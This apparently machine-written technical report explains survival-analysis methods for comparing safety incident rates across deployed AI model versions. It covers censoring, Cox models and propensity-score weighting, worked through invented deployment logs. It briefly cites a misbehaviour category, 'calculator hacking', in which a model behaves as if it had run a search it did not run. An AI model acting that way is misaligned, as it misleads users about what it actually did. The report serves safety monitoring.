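# Comparing safety incident rates between deployed AI model versions when the newer ones are still in use

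## What a deployment log records and what is being compared

Comparing safety incident rates between deployed AI model versions means using records of real use to find out whether customers on one version go longer without a safety incident than customers on another. Developers often keep several versions in service at once. A deployment log records which version each customer started on, the date they started, and when any incident occurred. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to a new version, such as a filter that blocks certain actions, and the safety team extracts the log three months after the release. The log shows many incidents for the old version and few for the new one. The safeguard may have delayed incidents, or the new version may only look safer because most of its customers haven't used it long enough to have one.

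This difficulty also arises in medicine, where studies close while many patients are still alive, and in engineering, where most machines in a fleet are still running when someone counts the failures. Statisticians handle it with a standard set of methods called survival analysis. Before using them, an analyst has to decide what the event is, what it happens to, and which clock measures the time until it happens.

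A count of incidents alone is not enough to compare versions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that it mixes at least three things: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely the system is used, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. They recommend putting every monitoring question into one form, which names a subject, its opportunity for harm, a countable event and a timeframe. In that form, the safety team's question becomes: among customer deployments that start on a given version and go into use, how many have a first reported safety incident within a given number of months? The question specifies reported incidents because an incident enters the log only if it occurs, someone notices it and someone reports it. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*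 that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally in September 2026. Such a change can increase the number of recorded incidents even if the models' behavior stays the same.

### The unit and the clock

The unit of comparison can be a single conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses this unit for about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Automated graders checked the last response in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehaviour. One category, calculator hacking (the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search), occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4. A large sample helps greatly when rates are this low. But the data no longer contained the identifiers that link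 conversations to accounts, so nobody can tell whether a thousand bad conversations came from a thousand customers or just one, or how long any customer went without one.

At the other extreme, the version itself could be the unit, since the developer applied the safeguard to the version as a whole. That leaves only two observations, so there is no way to tell the safeguard's effect from that of any other difference between the versions. Keller, Deemer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, criticise an exercise trial for the same flaw. The trial had 102 participants on four campuses, with a different training load on each of three campuses and a control group on the fourth. Because load and campus coincided, no analysis could separate their effects, and recruiting more women on the same four campuses would not have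 helped.

The unit of comparison is the account, meaning one customer deployment that starts on one model version and is recorded from that day. A log holds hundreds or thousands of accounts, each with a definite start date and, if any incident is reported, a definite time for the first one. All accounts on the new version share whatever else came with it, such as new training data or different default settings. The comparison can therefore establish a difference between the two versions as the developer shipped them, but attributing that difference to a safeguard in the new version takes further evidence, for example from accounts on that version with the safeguard switched off. Behaviour can also vary while the version stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within a single deployment than it changed from one deployment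 to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) complicate that comparison.

How to measure time is a separate choice. *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis* (2015) gives car warranties as an example with more than one plausible time scale, because they commonly limit both calendar time and mileage. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2007) uses the term "running time" for measures of use such as mileage, operating hours and accumulated load. Research on AI agents has mostly used running time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) counts the steps until an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode, and stops the count at step 20. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines studies that use the task as the unit and measure time as the number of minutes a human would need for it.

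In a deployment log, measuring the delay before an account's first incident by amount of use, such as the number of requests, adjusts for how heavily each account uses the model. An account that sends 10,000 requests a day will probably reach its first incident sooner than one that sends ten, even if the model is no worse. This measure has two drawbacks. A safeguard that refuses more requests may lead customers to send fewer, so the new version would change both the risk and the scale used to measure the delay. Usage counters can also be wrong. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) studies 504,656 hard drives of the storage company Backblaze. Amer and Long wanted to measure age in power-on hours because many drives were already in service when they entered the log. But on 21,404 drives, a later reading of the hour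 counter disagreed with the earliest one by more than 45 days and by more than a tenth of the time elapsed. They took the earliest usable reading and let age advance with the calendar from there. Days or months since an account's start are a less refined measure, but every log has them, and they match the plain meaning of "delay".

Comparing two groups by calendar date rather than by time since each member started can produce a spurious difference. Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues (2026), in *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications*, used German insurance data on 29,607 elderly fracture patients to compare deaths before and after their hospitals gained a quality certificate. When the time scale was calendar date, patients treated after certification appeared to die at 1.13 times the rate of those treated before (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.23). When it was time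 since admission, the ratio was 1.04 (0.99 to 1.10). The risk of death is highest just after admission and then falls. On any date when both groups were under observation, the earlier patients had been in the study longer, so their risk had fallen further. A statistical model with both time scales gave a ratio of 1.00, and a comparison of patients admitted on the same date gave 0.99. The same bias can arise when one model version follows another. If incidents are most frequent in an account's first weeks, a comparison by date sets older accounts on the old version against newer accounts on the new one, which makes the new version look worse than it is.

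Counting months from each account's start compares accounts at the same age. But an old account's first month may fall nine months before a new account's, and users or attackers may have changed in between.

### Records that end without an incident

An account's record is right-censored when follow-up ends before any incident. The analyst then knows only that the time to first incident exceeds the time observed. Discarding these records would be a serious mistake, because they belong to the accounts that went longest without an incident. Amer and Long mention an earlier analysis of the Backblaze drives that fitted lifetimes to failed drives alone, and note that its result describes only those drives. In their own data, 31,899 records end in a failure, 352,380 belong to drives still in service at the end, and 120,377 belong to drives removed without a recorded failure.

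Follow-up in a deployment log ends in the same ways. The first cause of censoring is the cut-off date, the day the team extracts the log. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* calls this administrative censoring. The cut-off date is unrelated to the state of any particular account, but its effect depends heavily on the version, because every account on a version released three months before that date has at most three months of follow-up.

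Accounts that left or moved to another version need closer scrutiny. The standard methods require that those who drop out of observation at a given time be as likely to have a later event as those who remain, a condition that Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) call non-informative censoring in *Survival Analysis Part I*. A customer who has just had a near miss may well cancel or move to the version with the safeguard. The old version then loses an account shortly before the incident that would have counted against it, and looks safer than it was. The hard drives show such a pattern. Among drives removed singly or in small groups, 32% had given a warning of trouble, compared with 9.5% of the drives in service. Amer and Long tested how much this could matter by counting removals as failures. Counting those small removals raised the estimated failure rate at five years by 5 to 11%. Counting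 every removed drive that had ever given a warning doubled it, though they regard that scenario as deliberately severe. A safety team can run the same test on the accounts that left.

When an account moves to the new version, analysts usually end its record on the old version that day. *Housing Instability and Type 2 Diabetes Outcomes* treats people who cross from one group to the other the same way, because their later data would distort the estimate for their original group, and deleting them altogether would remove a non-random part of that group. The account also does not start a second record on the new version, because it already has months of use when it arrives.

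Whether a departure counts as censoring depends on the question. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* defines a censoring event as one that leaves the later outcomes of interest unknown. Suppose a customer that has had no incidents shuts down its deployment in month five. If the team wants to know whether an incident would have followed had the deployment continued, the record is censored because that outcome is unknown. If the team wants to know how many accounts ever have an incident on this version, including accounts that close, the record is not censored because this account is known never to have one.

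### Six rows of a log

The following rows are invented. The old version came out twelve months before the cut-off date and the new one three months before. Each account started on the day its version came out.

| Account | Version | Months observed | How the record ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | 1 | first reported incident |
| B | old | 5 | customer left |
| C | old | 7 | first reported incident |
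| D | old | 10 | moved to the new version |
| E | new | 2 | first reported incident |
| F | new | 3 | still running at the cut-off date |

Write T for an account's time to first reported incident. The survival curve gives the probability that an account is still without an incident at time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the rate of first incidents at a given moment among accounts that have had none so far. For a very short interval Δ,

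h(t) ≈ P(t ≤ T < t + Δ, given that T ≥ t) / Δ

The hazard is a rate, not a probability, so a constant hazard of 0.20 per month gives an account an 18% chance of an incident in its first month, since 1 − exp(−0.20) ≈ 0.18. The hazard and S(t) determine each other through S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate recovers the survival curve from a log with censored records. At each incident time one counts the accounts still at risk, n, and the incidents at that time, d, and multiplies the fractions that came through:

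Ŝ(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all incident times up to t

On the old version, four accounts are at risk when A has its incident in month 1, so the estimated share of accounts without an incident falls to 3/4. Only C and D are still at risk in month 7, when C's incident lowers the estimate to 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. B counts in the estimate only for as long as the log followed it. Ignoring the censoring would give 0.5 if B and D were counted as accounts with no incident, or zero if they were left out as incomplete. For the new version, the curve falls to 1/2 at month 2 and stops at month 3, and the log contains no information about later months.

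The share of accounts with an incident also does not show when the incidents happened. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example, 81% of patients relapsed with radiotherapy alone and 69% with radiotherapy and chemotherapy, a seemingly modest difference. The median time without relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments.

To reduce the comparison of two curves to one number, analysts mostly use the Cox model, which Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part II*, describe as the most common method in medical research for relating survival times to several factors at once. With x = 1 for the new version and x = 0 for the old,

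h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t), the baseline hazard, is the hazard on the old version, and it may vary over time in any way. The hazard ratio is θ = exp(β). A value of 0.5 means that at every moment the new version has half the old version's rate of first incidents. The statistical model assumes that this ratio is constant over time, which is known as proportional hazards, even if the true ratio changes.

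The estimate of θ is based on the probability, for each incident, that it would happen to the account it did rather than to another account at risk at that time. In this calculation, each account on the old version has weight 1 and each account on the new version has weight θ.

| Month | Incident | At risk, old version | At risk, new version | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B, C, D | E, F | 1 / (4 + 2θ) |
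| 2 | E | B, C, D | E, F | θ / (3 + 2θ) |
| 7 | C | C, D | none | 1 / 2 |

The product of the three probabilities is the partial likelihood, and the estimate is the value of θ that makes it largest. For these rows that is √3, or about 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 28, so three incidents are too few to show which version has the higher incident rate. In the last row of the table, no account on the new version is still at risk when C has its incident, so θ drops out of the probability. Incidents on the old version after month 3 therefore affect its survival curve but not the hazard ratio. In this way the Cox model already avoids the crudest mistake, which is comparing twelve months of incidents on the old version with three months on the new one.

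Which accounts are at risk when an incident occurs depends on the time scale. *Analysis of follow-up data in large biobank cohorts* explains this for studies that must choose between a person's age and other time scales. If time is measured by calendar date, E's incident falls in the eleventh month after the old version's release. By then A and C have had their incidents, B has left and D has moved, so there is no account on the old version to compare with E.

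### The constructed log

Six rows are too few to show how the methods go wrong, so this report also uses a larger invented log, called the constructed log. It has 1,000 accounts, 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk. Within each group, the hazard is constant over time.

| Accounts | Number | Monthly hazard, old version | Monthly hazard, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 200 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Low-risk | 800 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

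Each account starts on one version with no prior use. Its record ends at its first incident or at the cut-off date, which comes after 12 months for accounts on the old version and 3 months for accounts on the new one. The hazards are far higher than a developer would tolerate in practice, so that effects that would otherwise appear only in the third decimal place are easy to see.

The safeguard in this log halves every account's hazard by construction, but the raw counts overstate its effect. If all 1,000 accounts ran on the old version for 12 months, about 272 would have a first incident. If all ran on the new version for 3 months, about 64 would, less than a quarter as many. But even if the new version's safeguard did nothing, only about 114 accounts would have a first incident in 3 months, so most of the gap between 272 and 64 comes from the new version's shorter time in use.

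The hazard ratio in this log has two meanings, and their values diverge later. The conditional hazard ratio compares the two versions for accounts with the same characteristics. It is 0.10/0.20 among high-risk accounts and 0.005/0.01 among low-risk accounts, which is 0.5 in both cases. The marginal hazard ratio compares the two versions' hazards averaged over the whole mix of accounts. *The performance of different propensity score methods for estimating marginal hazard ratios* (Austin, 2012) defines a conditional effect as the average effect of treating an individual subject, and a marginal effect as the average effect of moving an entire population from untreated to treated. A customer deciding whether to switch would want the conditional ratio, while a developer deciding whether to move everybody to the new version would want the marginal one.

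On the first day the two ratios agree. The average hazard over the mix is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.048 per month on the old version and 0.024 on the new, so the ratio is again 0.5. The marginal ratio then changes over time, even though the safeguard halves every account's hazard at every moment. The two kinds of effect coincide for differences in means or in proportions, as Austin notes, but generally not for hazard ratios. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) derives the discrepancy for a characteristic unrelated to a subject's group, so it arises even in a perfectly randomised comparison. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) shows that the marginal ratio's course over time depends on the shape of the baseline hazard and on the mix of subjects, yet a Cox model with the version as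 its only variable returns a single ratio for the whole period.

Even the first-day value of 0.5 will appear in the log only if high-risk accounts are equally common on both versions, and that depends on which version customers choose.

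## Customers who choose the new version: weighting and matching on the propensity score

High-risk accounts will rarely be equally common on both versions. A customer whose agents can delete files or send payments has more reason than most to want an added safeguard, while one with a simple question-answering tool may be content with the old version. In the constructed log, 150 of the 200 high-risk accounts are on the new version, compared with 250 of the 800 low-risk accounts. High-risk accounts therefore make up 37.5% of the 400 accounts on the new version and 8.3% of the 600 on the old.

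This comparison uses only each account's first three months, which the log covers for every account. In that time, a high-risk account has a 45.1% chance of a first incident on the old version and 25.9% on the new. For a low-risk account, the chances are 2.96% and 1.49%. The new version is better for both kinds of account, yet 10.65% of all accounts on it have an incident, against 6.47% on the old, which makes the safeguard appear to raise the risk by 65%. This is confounding, because an account's risk level affects both the version it is on and whether it has an incident.

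Comparing the versions within each risk group works when the groups are based on a single characteristic, but accounts differ in industry, volume of use, tool permissions, number of end users and many other characteristics, and few accounts match on all of them. The propensity score replaces these characteristics with one number, the probability that an account is on the new version given what the log recorded about it at the start.

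### Treatment weights

In the constructed log the propensity score is 150/200 = 0.75 for high-risk accounts and 250/800 = 0.3125 for low-risk ones. The treatment weight of an account is one over the probability of the version it actually had. With x = 1 for the new version, x = 0 for the old, and e for the propensity score,

w = x/e + (1 − x)/(1 − e)

| Accounts | Number | Probability of the version they had | Treatment weight | Weighted number | Three-month risk | Weighted incidents |
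|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, new version | 150 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 200 | 25.9% | 51.8 |
| Low-risk, new version | 250 | 0.3125 | 3.2 | 800 | 1.49% | 11.9 |
| High-risk, old version | 50 | 0.25 | 4 | 200 | 45.1% | 90.2 |
| Low-risk, old version | 550 | 0.6875 | 1.45 | 800 | 2.96% | 23.6 |

Each of the 50 high-risk accounts on the old version counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar accounts on the new version. After weighting, each version has 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk accounts, the same mix as the whole log. The three-month risk is 6.4% on the new version and 11.4% on the old, a ratio of 0.56. These are the risks that would result if all 1,000 accounts ran on one version and then on the other. The ratio is above 0.5 because halving a high hazard cuts the probability of an incident within three months by slightly less than half. Among high-risk accounts,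 the ratio is 0.57.

To estimate a hazard ratio, the analyst fits a Cox model with the same weights and with the version as its only variable. At each incident, an account at risk on the old version counts as its weight w instead of 1, and an account on the new version counts as wθ instead of θ. An incident at an account with weight 4 also counts four times. The weighted model estimates the marginal hazard ratio, because weighting makes the mix of accounts on each version match the mix of all accounts.

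Propensity scores are unknown in practice, so analysts usually estimate them with logistic regression of the version on the recorded characteristics. In his simulations of marginal hazard ratios, Austin included characteristics that affect the outcome and left out those that affect only the choice of treatment, because earlier work had found that this gave better estimates. A customer's billing cycle may predict the version well, but if it has nothing to do with incidents, including it only makes the weights more extreme. Characteristics recorded after the start shouldn't be in the score. Adjusting for later usage, which the safeguard may itself reduce, would remove part of the effect under study.

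### One-to-one and full matching

An analyst can also pair each account on the new version with an old-version account that has a similar propensity score, instead of weighting accounts, and compare incidents among the pairs. *A comparison of 12 algorithms for matching on the propensity score* (Austin, 2013) tested several ways of forming the pairs. Greedy matching takes new-version accounts one at a time and gives each the nearest old-version account still available. Optimal matching minimises the average distance over all pairs. Either method can match every new-version account if there are enough old-version ones, even if some pairs are poor matches. A caliper forbids pairs whose scores differ by more than a set amount, commonly 0.2 standard deviations of the logit of the score, ln(e/(1 − e)). Across the paper's 25 scenarios, caliper matching tended to give less biased estimates than greedy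 or optimal matching without a caliper, and the order of matching made little difference.

The constructed log shows why a caliper helps. There are 150 high-risk accounts on the new version and only 50 on the old, so 100 of them have no high-risk partner. Without a caliper, these 100 would be matched to low-risk accounts. The risk among matched accounts would then be 10.65% on the new version and 8.2% on the old, and the safeguard would again seem harmful. A caliper excludes the 100 accounts. The remaining 50 high-risk pairs and 250 low-risk pairs give a risk of 5.6% on the new version and 10.0% on the old, a ratio of 0.56.

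This is the same ratio as with weighting, but it describes a different population. High-risk accounts are 17% of the matched pairs, against 20% of the log and 37.5% of the accounts on the new version. Pair matching is normally used to estimate the effect among the treated, here the accounts that took the new version. For those 400 accounts, the risk would have been 18.8% on the old version instead of 10.65%, a reduction of about eight percentage points. Among the matched pairs the reduction is only 4.4 points, because matching discarded many of the high-risk accounts, which benefit most from the new version. The ratios are nearly the same (0.57 for the 400 accounts and 0.56 for the matched pairs), so a team that reports only ratios could easily miss the difference.

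Full matching keeps everyone. It sorts accounts into sets that each contain at least one account from each version, and chooses the sets so that scores within them are as close as possible. Barros and Häggström (2024), in *Impact of Non-Informative Censoring on Propensity Score Based Estimation*, give the weights that follow. If p is the share of all accounts on the new version, and a set holds n₁ accounts on the new version and n₀ on the old, then

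weight on the new version = p × (n₁ + n₀)/n₁

weight on the old version = (1 − p) × (n₁ + n₀)/n₀

In the constructed log, p is 0.4. The high-risk accounts form 50 sets, each with three new-version accounts weighted 0.4 × 4/3 = 0.53 and one old-version account weighted 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The low-risk accounts form 200 sets with one new-version and two old-version accounts, and 50 sets with one new-version and three old-version accounts. The weighted totals are 80 high-risk and 320 low-risk accounts on the new version, and 120 and 480 on the old. High-risk accounts make up 20% of each version's weighted total, so the risks are again 6.4% and 11.4%. The weights equal the treatment weights multiplied by the share of accounts on each version, except for small differences because the low-risk sets are uneven.

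### Balance checks and standard errors

Weighting or matching should make the two versions alike in every recorded characteristic, and an analyst can check this before looking at any incident. The usual measure is the standardized difference, the difference between the two means divided by a pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean on new − mean on old) / √((variance on new + variance on old)/2)

For the share of high-risk accounts, d is 0.74 before weighting and zero after. *Propensity score weighted Cox regression for survival outcomes in observational studies* (Zhao, Yang and Li, 2026) treats anything above 0.1 as substantial imbalance. In its data on three weight-loss drugs, d for obesity between users of two of the drugs was 0.84 before weighting and 0.01 after. If a characteristic remains unbalanced, the analyst revises the propensity model and tries again. The check covers only the start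 of follow-up, and the groups using each version can become unbalanced later as accounts have incidents.

Weighting turns 1,000 accounts into 2,000 weighted ones without adding any information, so an ordinary Cox program that counts the weighted accounts as real ones will give standard errors that are too small. A robust or "sandwich" variance estimator avoids this by using each actual account's contribution to the estimate. A common rule of thumb for the information left after weighting is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the 400 accounts on the new version carry about as much information as 354 equally weighted ones, and the 600 on the old version about as much as 509.

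With matched pairs, by contrast, standard errors that ignored the pairing were on average 28% too large in Austin's simulations, and robust ones were 9% too large. The analyst can also resample the accounts many times and measure how much the estimate varies (the bootstrap). But when incidents are few, some resampled logs may contain none, as Zhao and colleagues warn, and the computation can fail.

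### Which methods recover the marginal hazard ratio

The constructed log is too simple to show how these methods behave when many characteristics matter and the propensity score has to be estimated. Austin tested this by simulation. Each simulated subject had ten characteristics. Seven affected the choice of treatment and seven affected the outcome, including four that affected both. He varied the treated share (5, 10 or 25%) and the true marginal hazard ratio (seven values from 0.8 to 2), and generated 10,000 datasets of 10,000 subjects for each of the 21 combinations. To set the true marginal hazard ratio, he simulated every subject's outcome both with and without treatment, fitted a Cox model to the two sets of outcomes together, and adjusted the conditional effect until the marginal ratio had the intended value.

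Treatment weights and one-to-one matching recovered the marginal hazard ratio with minimal bias. When both targeted the effect among the treated, weighting was more precise, with a mean squared error on the log scale that averaged 0.0017, against 0.0023 for matching. Austin also tested three other common uses of the propensity score, which did poorly: adding the score to the Cox model as a variable, dividing subjects into five strata by score, and fitting a Cox model that compared matched subjects only within their own pair. All three compare subjects with similar scores, so they estimate a conditional ratio. But they missed the conditional ratio that Austin had built into the data, and he could not say which one they do estimate.

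*Performance of Different Propensity Score Methods in Simulated Cohort Studies* (Gruber, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tests the same choice on data closer to a real log. It uses the characteristics of real patients from the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-safety system and simulates only the treatments and outcomes. In the main scenario, a drug doubled every patient's hazard, but confounding was so strong that the unadjusted hazard ratio was 1.0. The true marginal ratio for the whole population was 1.57, and treatment weights gave about 1.61. Methods that conditioned on the propensity score were meant to estimate the conditional ratio of 2.0, but their estimates ranged from 1.59 to 1.91.

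Bias after weighting or matching also depends on how strongly customers' characteristics influence which version they choose. Austin and Stuart (2017), in *The performance of inverse probability of treatment weighting and full matching*, found that both methods had negligible bias when characteristics had a weak to moderate influence on treatment. When the influence was strong, both were biased even with a correct propensity model, weighting more than full matching. They attributed this to extreme weights.

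If only 2 of the 200 high-risk accounts in the constructed log had stayed on the old version, each would have a weight of 100. The estimated risk on the old version would be 2.4%, 12.4% or 22.4%, depending on whether neither, one or both had an incident within three months. The risk on the new version is 6.4%, so the safeguard could look harmful or excellent because of chance in two accounts. There is about a 30% chance that neither would have an incident, which would make the new version appear almost three times as risky as the old.

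Austin and Stuart found that restricting the analysis, or adding a caliper to full matching, reduced the bias when the propensity model was correct. *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, which compares statistical and deep learning methods, uses a typical procedure. It multiplies each subject's weight by the overall share of subjects on the same treatment, and drops treated subjects with scores below the first percentile and untreated subjects with scores above the 99th. The multiplication alone would not help with the two accounts above, because it scales all weights on the old version by the same factor.

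These favourable results for weighting and matching were obtained without censoring, meaning that every subject was followed until the event occurred. Gruber and colleagues point this out about Austin's simulations, and Barros and Häggström about Austin and Stuart's work. A deployment log does not meet this condition. In the constructed log, about 850 of the 1,000 records end at the cut-off date without an incident, and balancing the accounts at the start does not lengthen the shorter records.

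### How version rollouts break the assumptions

A weighted comparison shows the effect of the version only if the log records every characteristic that affects both which version a customer chooses and how often it has incidents. Early adopters may differ from late ones in ways that no log records. They may have better security staff, who upgrade sooner and prevent incidents, or be bolder and give their agents more freedom.

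Weighting on a partial record can leave much of the confounding in place. Suppose the constructed log contained no risk level, only a flag for tool access that 80% of high-risk accounts and 20% of low-risk accounts have. Weighting on this flag balances it perfectly, with a standardized difference of zero. But the weighted risk is still 9.2% on the new version and 7.2% on the old, so the safeguard appears to raise the risk by 28%. No balance check on the flag can reveal the remaining confounding. When Gruber and colleagues added a strong hidden confounder to one scenario, every method they tried produced estimates far from its target.

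The next requirement is positivity, which means that every kind of account could have been on either version. Rollouts often violate it outright. If a developer upgrades everybody on one day, the probability of being on the new version is zero before that day and one after it. An account that started earlier has no comparable account on the new version, and its treatment weight for that version would be one divided by zero. If an analyst includes the start date in the propensity model, the scores will cluster near zero and one, and matching within a caliper will leave hardly any pairs.

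Leaving the start date out makes the weights look acceptable again, but it assumes that the date has no effect on risk. In the constructed log, accounts on the old version started nine months before those on the new one, so the weighted comparison works only because the hazards are the same on every date. Suppose instead that a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) spread during those nine months and doubled every account's hazard. High-risk accounts on the new version would then have a hazard of 0.20 and low-risk ones 0.01, the same as the old version's accounts had in their first three months. The weighted risk would be 11.4% on both versions, and a safeguard that halves the hazard would appear to do nothing. If misuse had fallen instead, the safeguard would appear more effective than it is.

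A developer can avoid much of this by offering both versions to new customers for some weeks after the release and comparing only the accounts that start in that period. The developer can then include the start date in the propensity model, because both versions have accounts with the same start dates. If the developer assigns some of these customers to a version at random, their propensity scores are known and even unrecorded characteristics balance on average. When most customers insist on the latest version, the developer can still use the first months of the few who start on the old one to check whether incidents have become more common for reasons unrelated to the safeguard.

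The method also assumes that one account's version does not affect another account's incidents. Attackers who encounter the safeguard may turn to customers on the old version, which raises the old version's hazard and makes the safeguard look better than it is. The opposite can happen if the developer learns from incidents on the old version and blocks the same attackers everywhere. Propensity scores cannot correct either problem because they describe each account separately.

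### More than two versions

Developers often have three or four versions in service, and comparing them two at a time produces hazard ratios that refer to different mixes of customers. Zhao and colleagues extend the weighted Cox model to any number of treatments. The analyst estimates each account's probability of being on each version, usually with multinomial logistic regression, and weights the account by one over the probability of the version it had. A single Cox model then includes an indicator for each version except the reference. Each coefficient is the logarithm of a version's marginal hazard ratio against the reference, and all the ratios refer to the same population.

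Positivity becomes harder to meet, because every kind of account now needs a real chance of being on every version. In a study of 94,313 heart failure patients on three weight-loss drugs, for example, one patient had an estimated probability of about one in ten million of receiving the drug they actually received. With ordinary treatment weights, one of the other drugs had a hazard ratio of 54.82 against that drug (95% confidence interval 8.11 to 370.38). Removing the 9.9% of patients with a probability below 0.05 reduced the ratio to 1.47 (1.29 to 1.68).

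Their preferred remedy is overlap weighting, which gives most weight to subjects who could plausibly have received any of the treatments. With e₁, e₂ and so on for the probabilities of the versions, the weight of an account on version j is

w = (1/eⱼ) / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + …)

With two versions, an account's overlap weight is the probability of the version it did not have, so no weight can exceed 1. In the drug study, overlap weights gave a ratio of 1.52 (1.34 to 1.73) without removing anyone. In simulations with three treatments and weak overlap, ordinary weights overstated one of the hazard ratios by about a third, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 62 to 70% of the time. Estimates from overlap weights were within about 5% of the value those weights are meant to estimate, and their intervals contained that value about 94% of the time.

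Overlap weighting, however, estimates the risk ratio for a different population. In the original constructed log, it gives 0.56, like the other methods. In the earlier case where only two high-risk accounts stayed on the old version, it gives a stable estimate by almost removing high-risk accounts, which fall from 20% of the log to about 1% of the comparison. A safety team that cares mainly about those accounts gains little from this stability, and would do better to report that the log can't be used to answer the question for them.

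The same approach can help separate the effect of a safeguard from the effect of the version that introduced it. If some customers on each version can switch the safeguard on or off, there are four combinations of version and setting. Zhao and colleagues define each combination as a separate treatment, with its own propensity score and its own hazard ratio against a common reference. Customers who turn a safeguard off probably differ from those who leave it on, so comparing settings within the new version is fair only if the log records why customers chose them.

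### Adding account characteristics to a weighted Cox model

An analyst who distrusts the propensity model may want to include the account characteristics in the Cox model as well. For many kinds of outcome, statisticians can combine a propensity model with an outcome model so that the estimate is right in large samples if either model is correct, a property called double robustness. Colson, Rudolph and colleagues (2016) compared many combinations of matching and analysis in *Optimizing matching and analysis combinations for estimating causal effects*, and found that full matching followed by a doubly robust analysis performed best.

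A weighted Cox model with added characteristics does not have this property, although some applied studies treat it as if it does. In *Propensity weighting plus adjustment in proportional hazards model is not doubly robust*, Gabriel, Sachs and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 datasets of 2,000 subjects with a true conditional hazard ratio of 2. The estimate was almost exact when the Cox model was correct and the weights were wrong. It was about 1.6 when the weights were correct and the Cox model was wrong, and about 1.3 when both were wrong. Correct weights therefore reduced the error from a wrong Cox model but did not remove it.

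Part of the explanation is that a Cox model that omits a characteristic, or includes it in the wrong form, estimates a different conditional ratio, however well the weights balance the groups. But Gabriel and colleagues show that converting the fitted model into survival curves and averaging them over all subjects does not restore double robustness. The exception is a treatment with no effect at all, for which correct weights are enough as long as censoring does not depend on treatment and characteristics in combination. The method can therefore be used to test whether the versions differ, but it does not protect an estimate of the size of the difference from a misspecified Cox model.

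A doubly robust estimate is available for the risk by a fixed time. For the new version, the analyst first predicts the three-month risk Q of every account in the log, as if it were on the new version, and averages the predictions. Then comes a correction, which compares the actual outcomes Y (1 for an incident, 0 for none) with the predictions for the accounts that really were on the new version:

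risk = average of Q + average of w × (Y − Q)

Both averages run over all 1,000 accounts, and w is zero for accounts on the old version. If the outcome model ignores risk levels and predicts 10.65% for everybody, the correct weights produce a correction of −4.3 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 6.4%. Now suppose the outcome model is right, predicting 25.9% and 1.49% for the two risk groups, but the analyst gives every account on the new version a weight of 2.5. The predictions already average 6.4%, and the correction is zero whatever the weights, because outcomes match predictions on average within each risk group. The same calculation for the old version gives 11.4%.

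Every account in this example is observed for the full three months. If some leave earlier, the method that Gabriel and colleagues recommend also weights accounts by one over the probability of still being observed. A wrong model of that probability can bias the estimate even if the models of version and outcome are both correct.

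## High-risk accounts drop out first: why the hazard ratio depends on the length of follow-up

Weighting gives both versions the same mix of accounts on the first day, 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk. Each first incident removes an account from the group still at risk. High-risk accounts tend to have their incidents sooner, so the average hazard of the remaining accounts falls over time. Epidemiologists call this the depletion of susceptibles. It happens faster on the old version, where each account's hazard is twice as high, so the two mixes diverge and the ratio of the versions' average hazards changes over time.

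### The ratio month by month

After 12 months on the old version, 200 × exp(−0.20 × 12) ≈ 18.1 high-risk accounts and 800 × exp(−0.01 × 12) ≈ 709.5 low-risk accounts are still without an incident. Their average hazard is (18.1 × 0.20 + 709.5 × 0.01)/727.7 = 0.0147 per month, less than a third of the 0.048 at the start. In general, if a share q of the accounts has hazard a and the rest have hazard b, the marginal hazard at time t is

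h(t) = [q × a × exp(−at) + (1 − q) × b × exp(−bt)] / [q × exp(−at) + (1 − q) × exp(−bt)]

The denominator is the survival curve S(t), and the numerator multiplies each group's surviving share by its hazard. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, derive this formula for a trial in which half the patients have a hazard of 0.5 and half a hazard of 0.1, and the treatment halves both. For the constructed log it gives these values:

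| Month | High-risk share of accounts at risk, old version | High-risk share, new version | Marginal hazard, old version | Marginal hazard, new version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0.0480 | 0.0240 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12.4% | 15.8% | 0.0335 | 0.0200 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 7.4% | 12.4% | 0.0241 | 0.0168 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 2.5% | 7.4% | 0.0147 | 0.0120 | 0.82 |
| 24 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.0105 | 0.0074 | 0.70 |

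The safeguard halves every account's hazard throughout these 24 months, but the hazard ratio rises because high-risk accounts drop out more slowly under the new version. In month 12, the comparison is between a riskier group with the safeguard and a less risky group without it, which hides most of the benefit.

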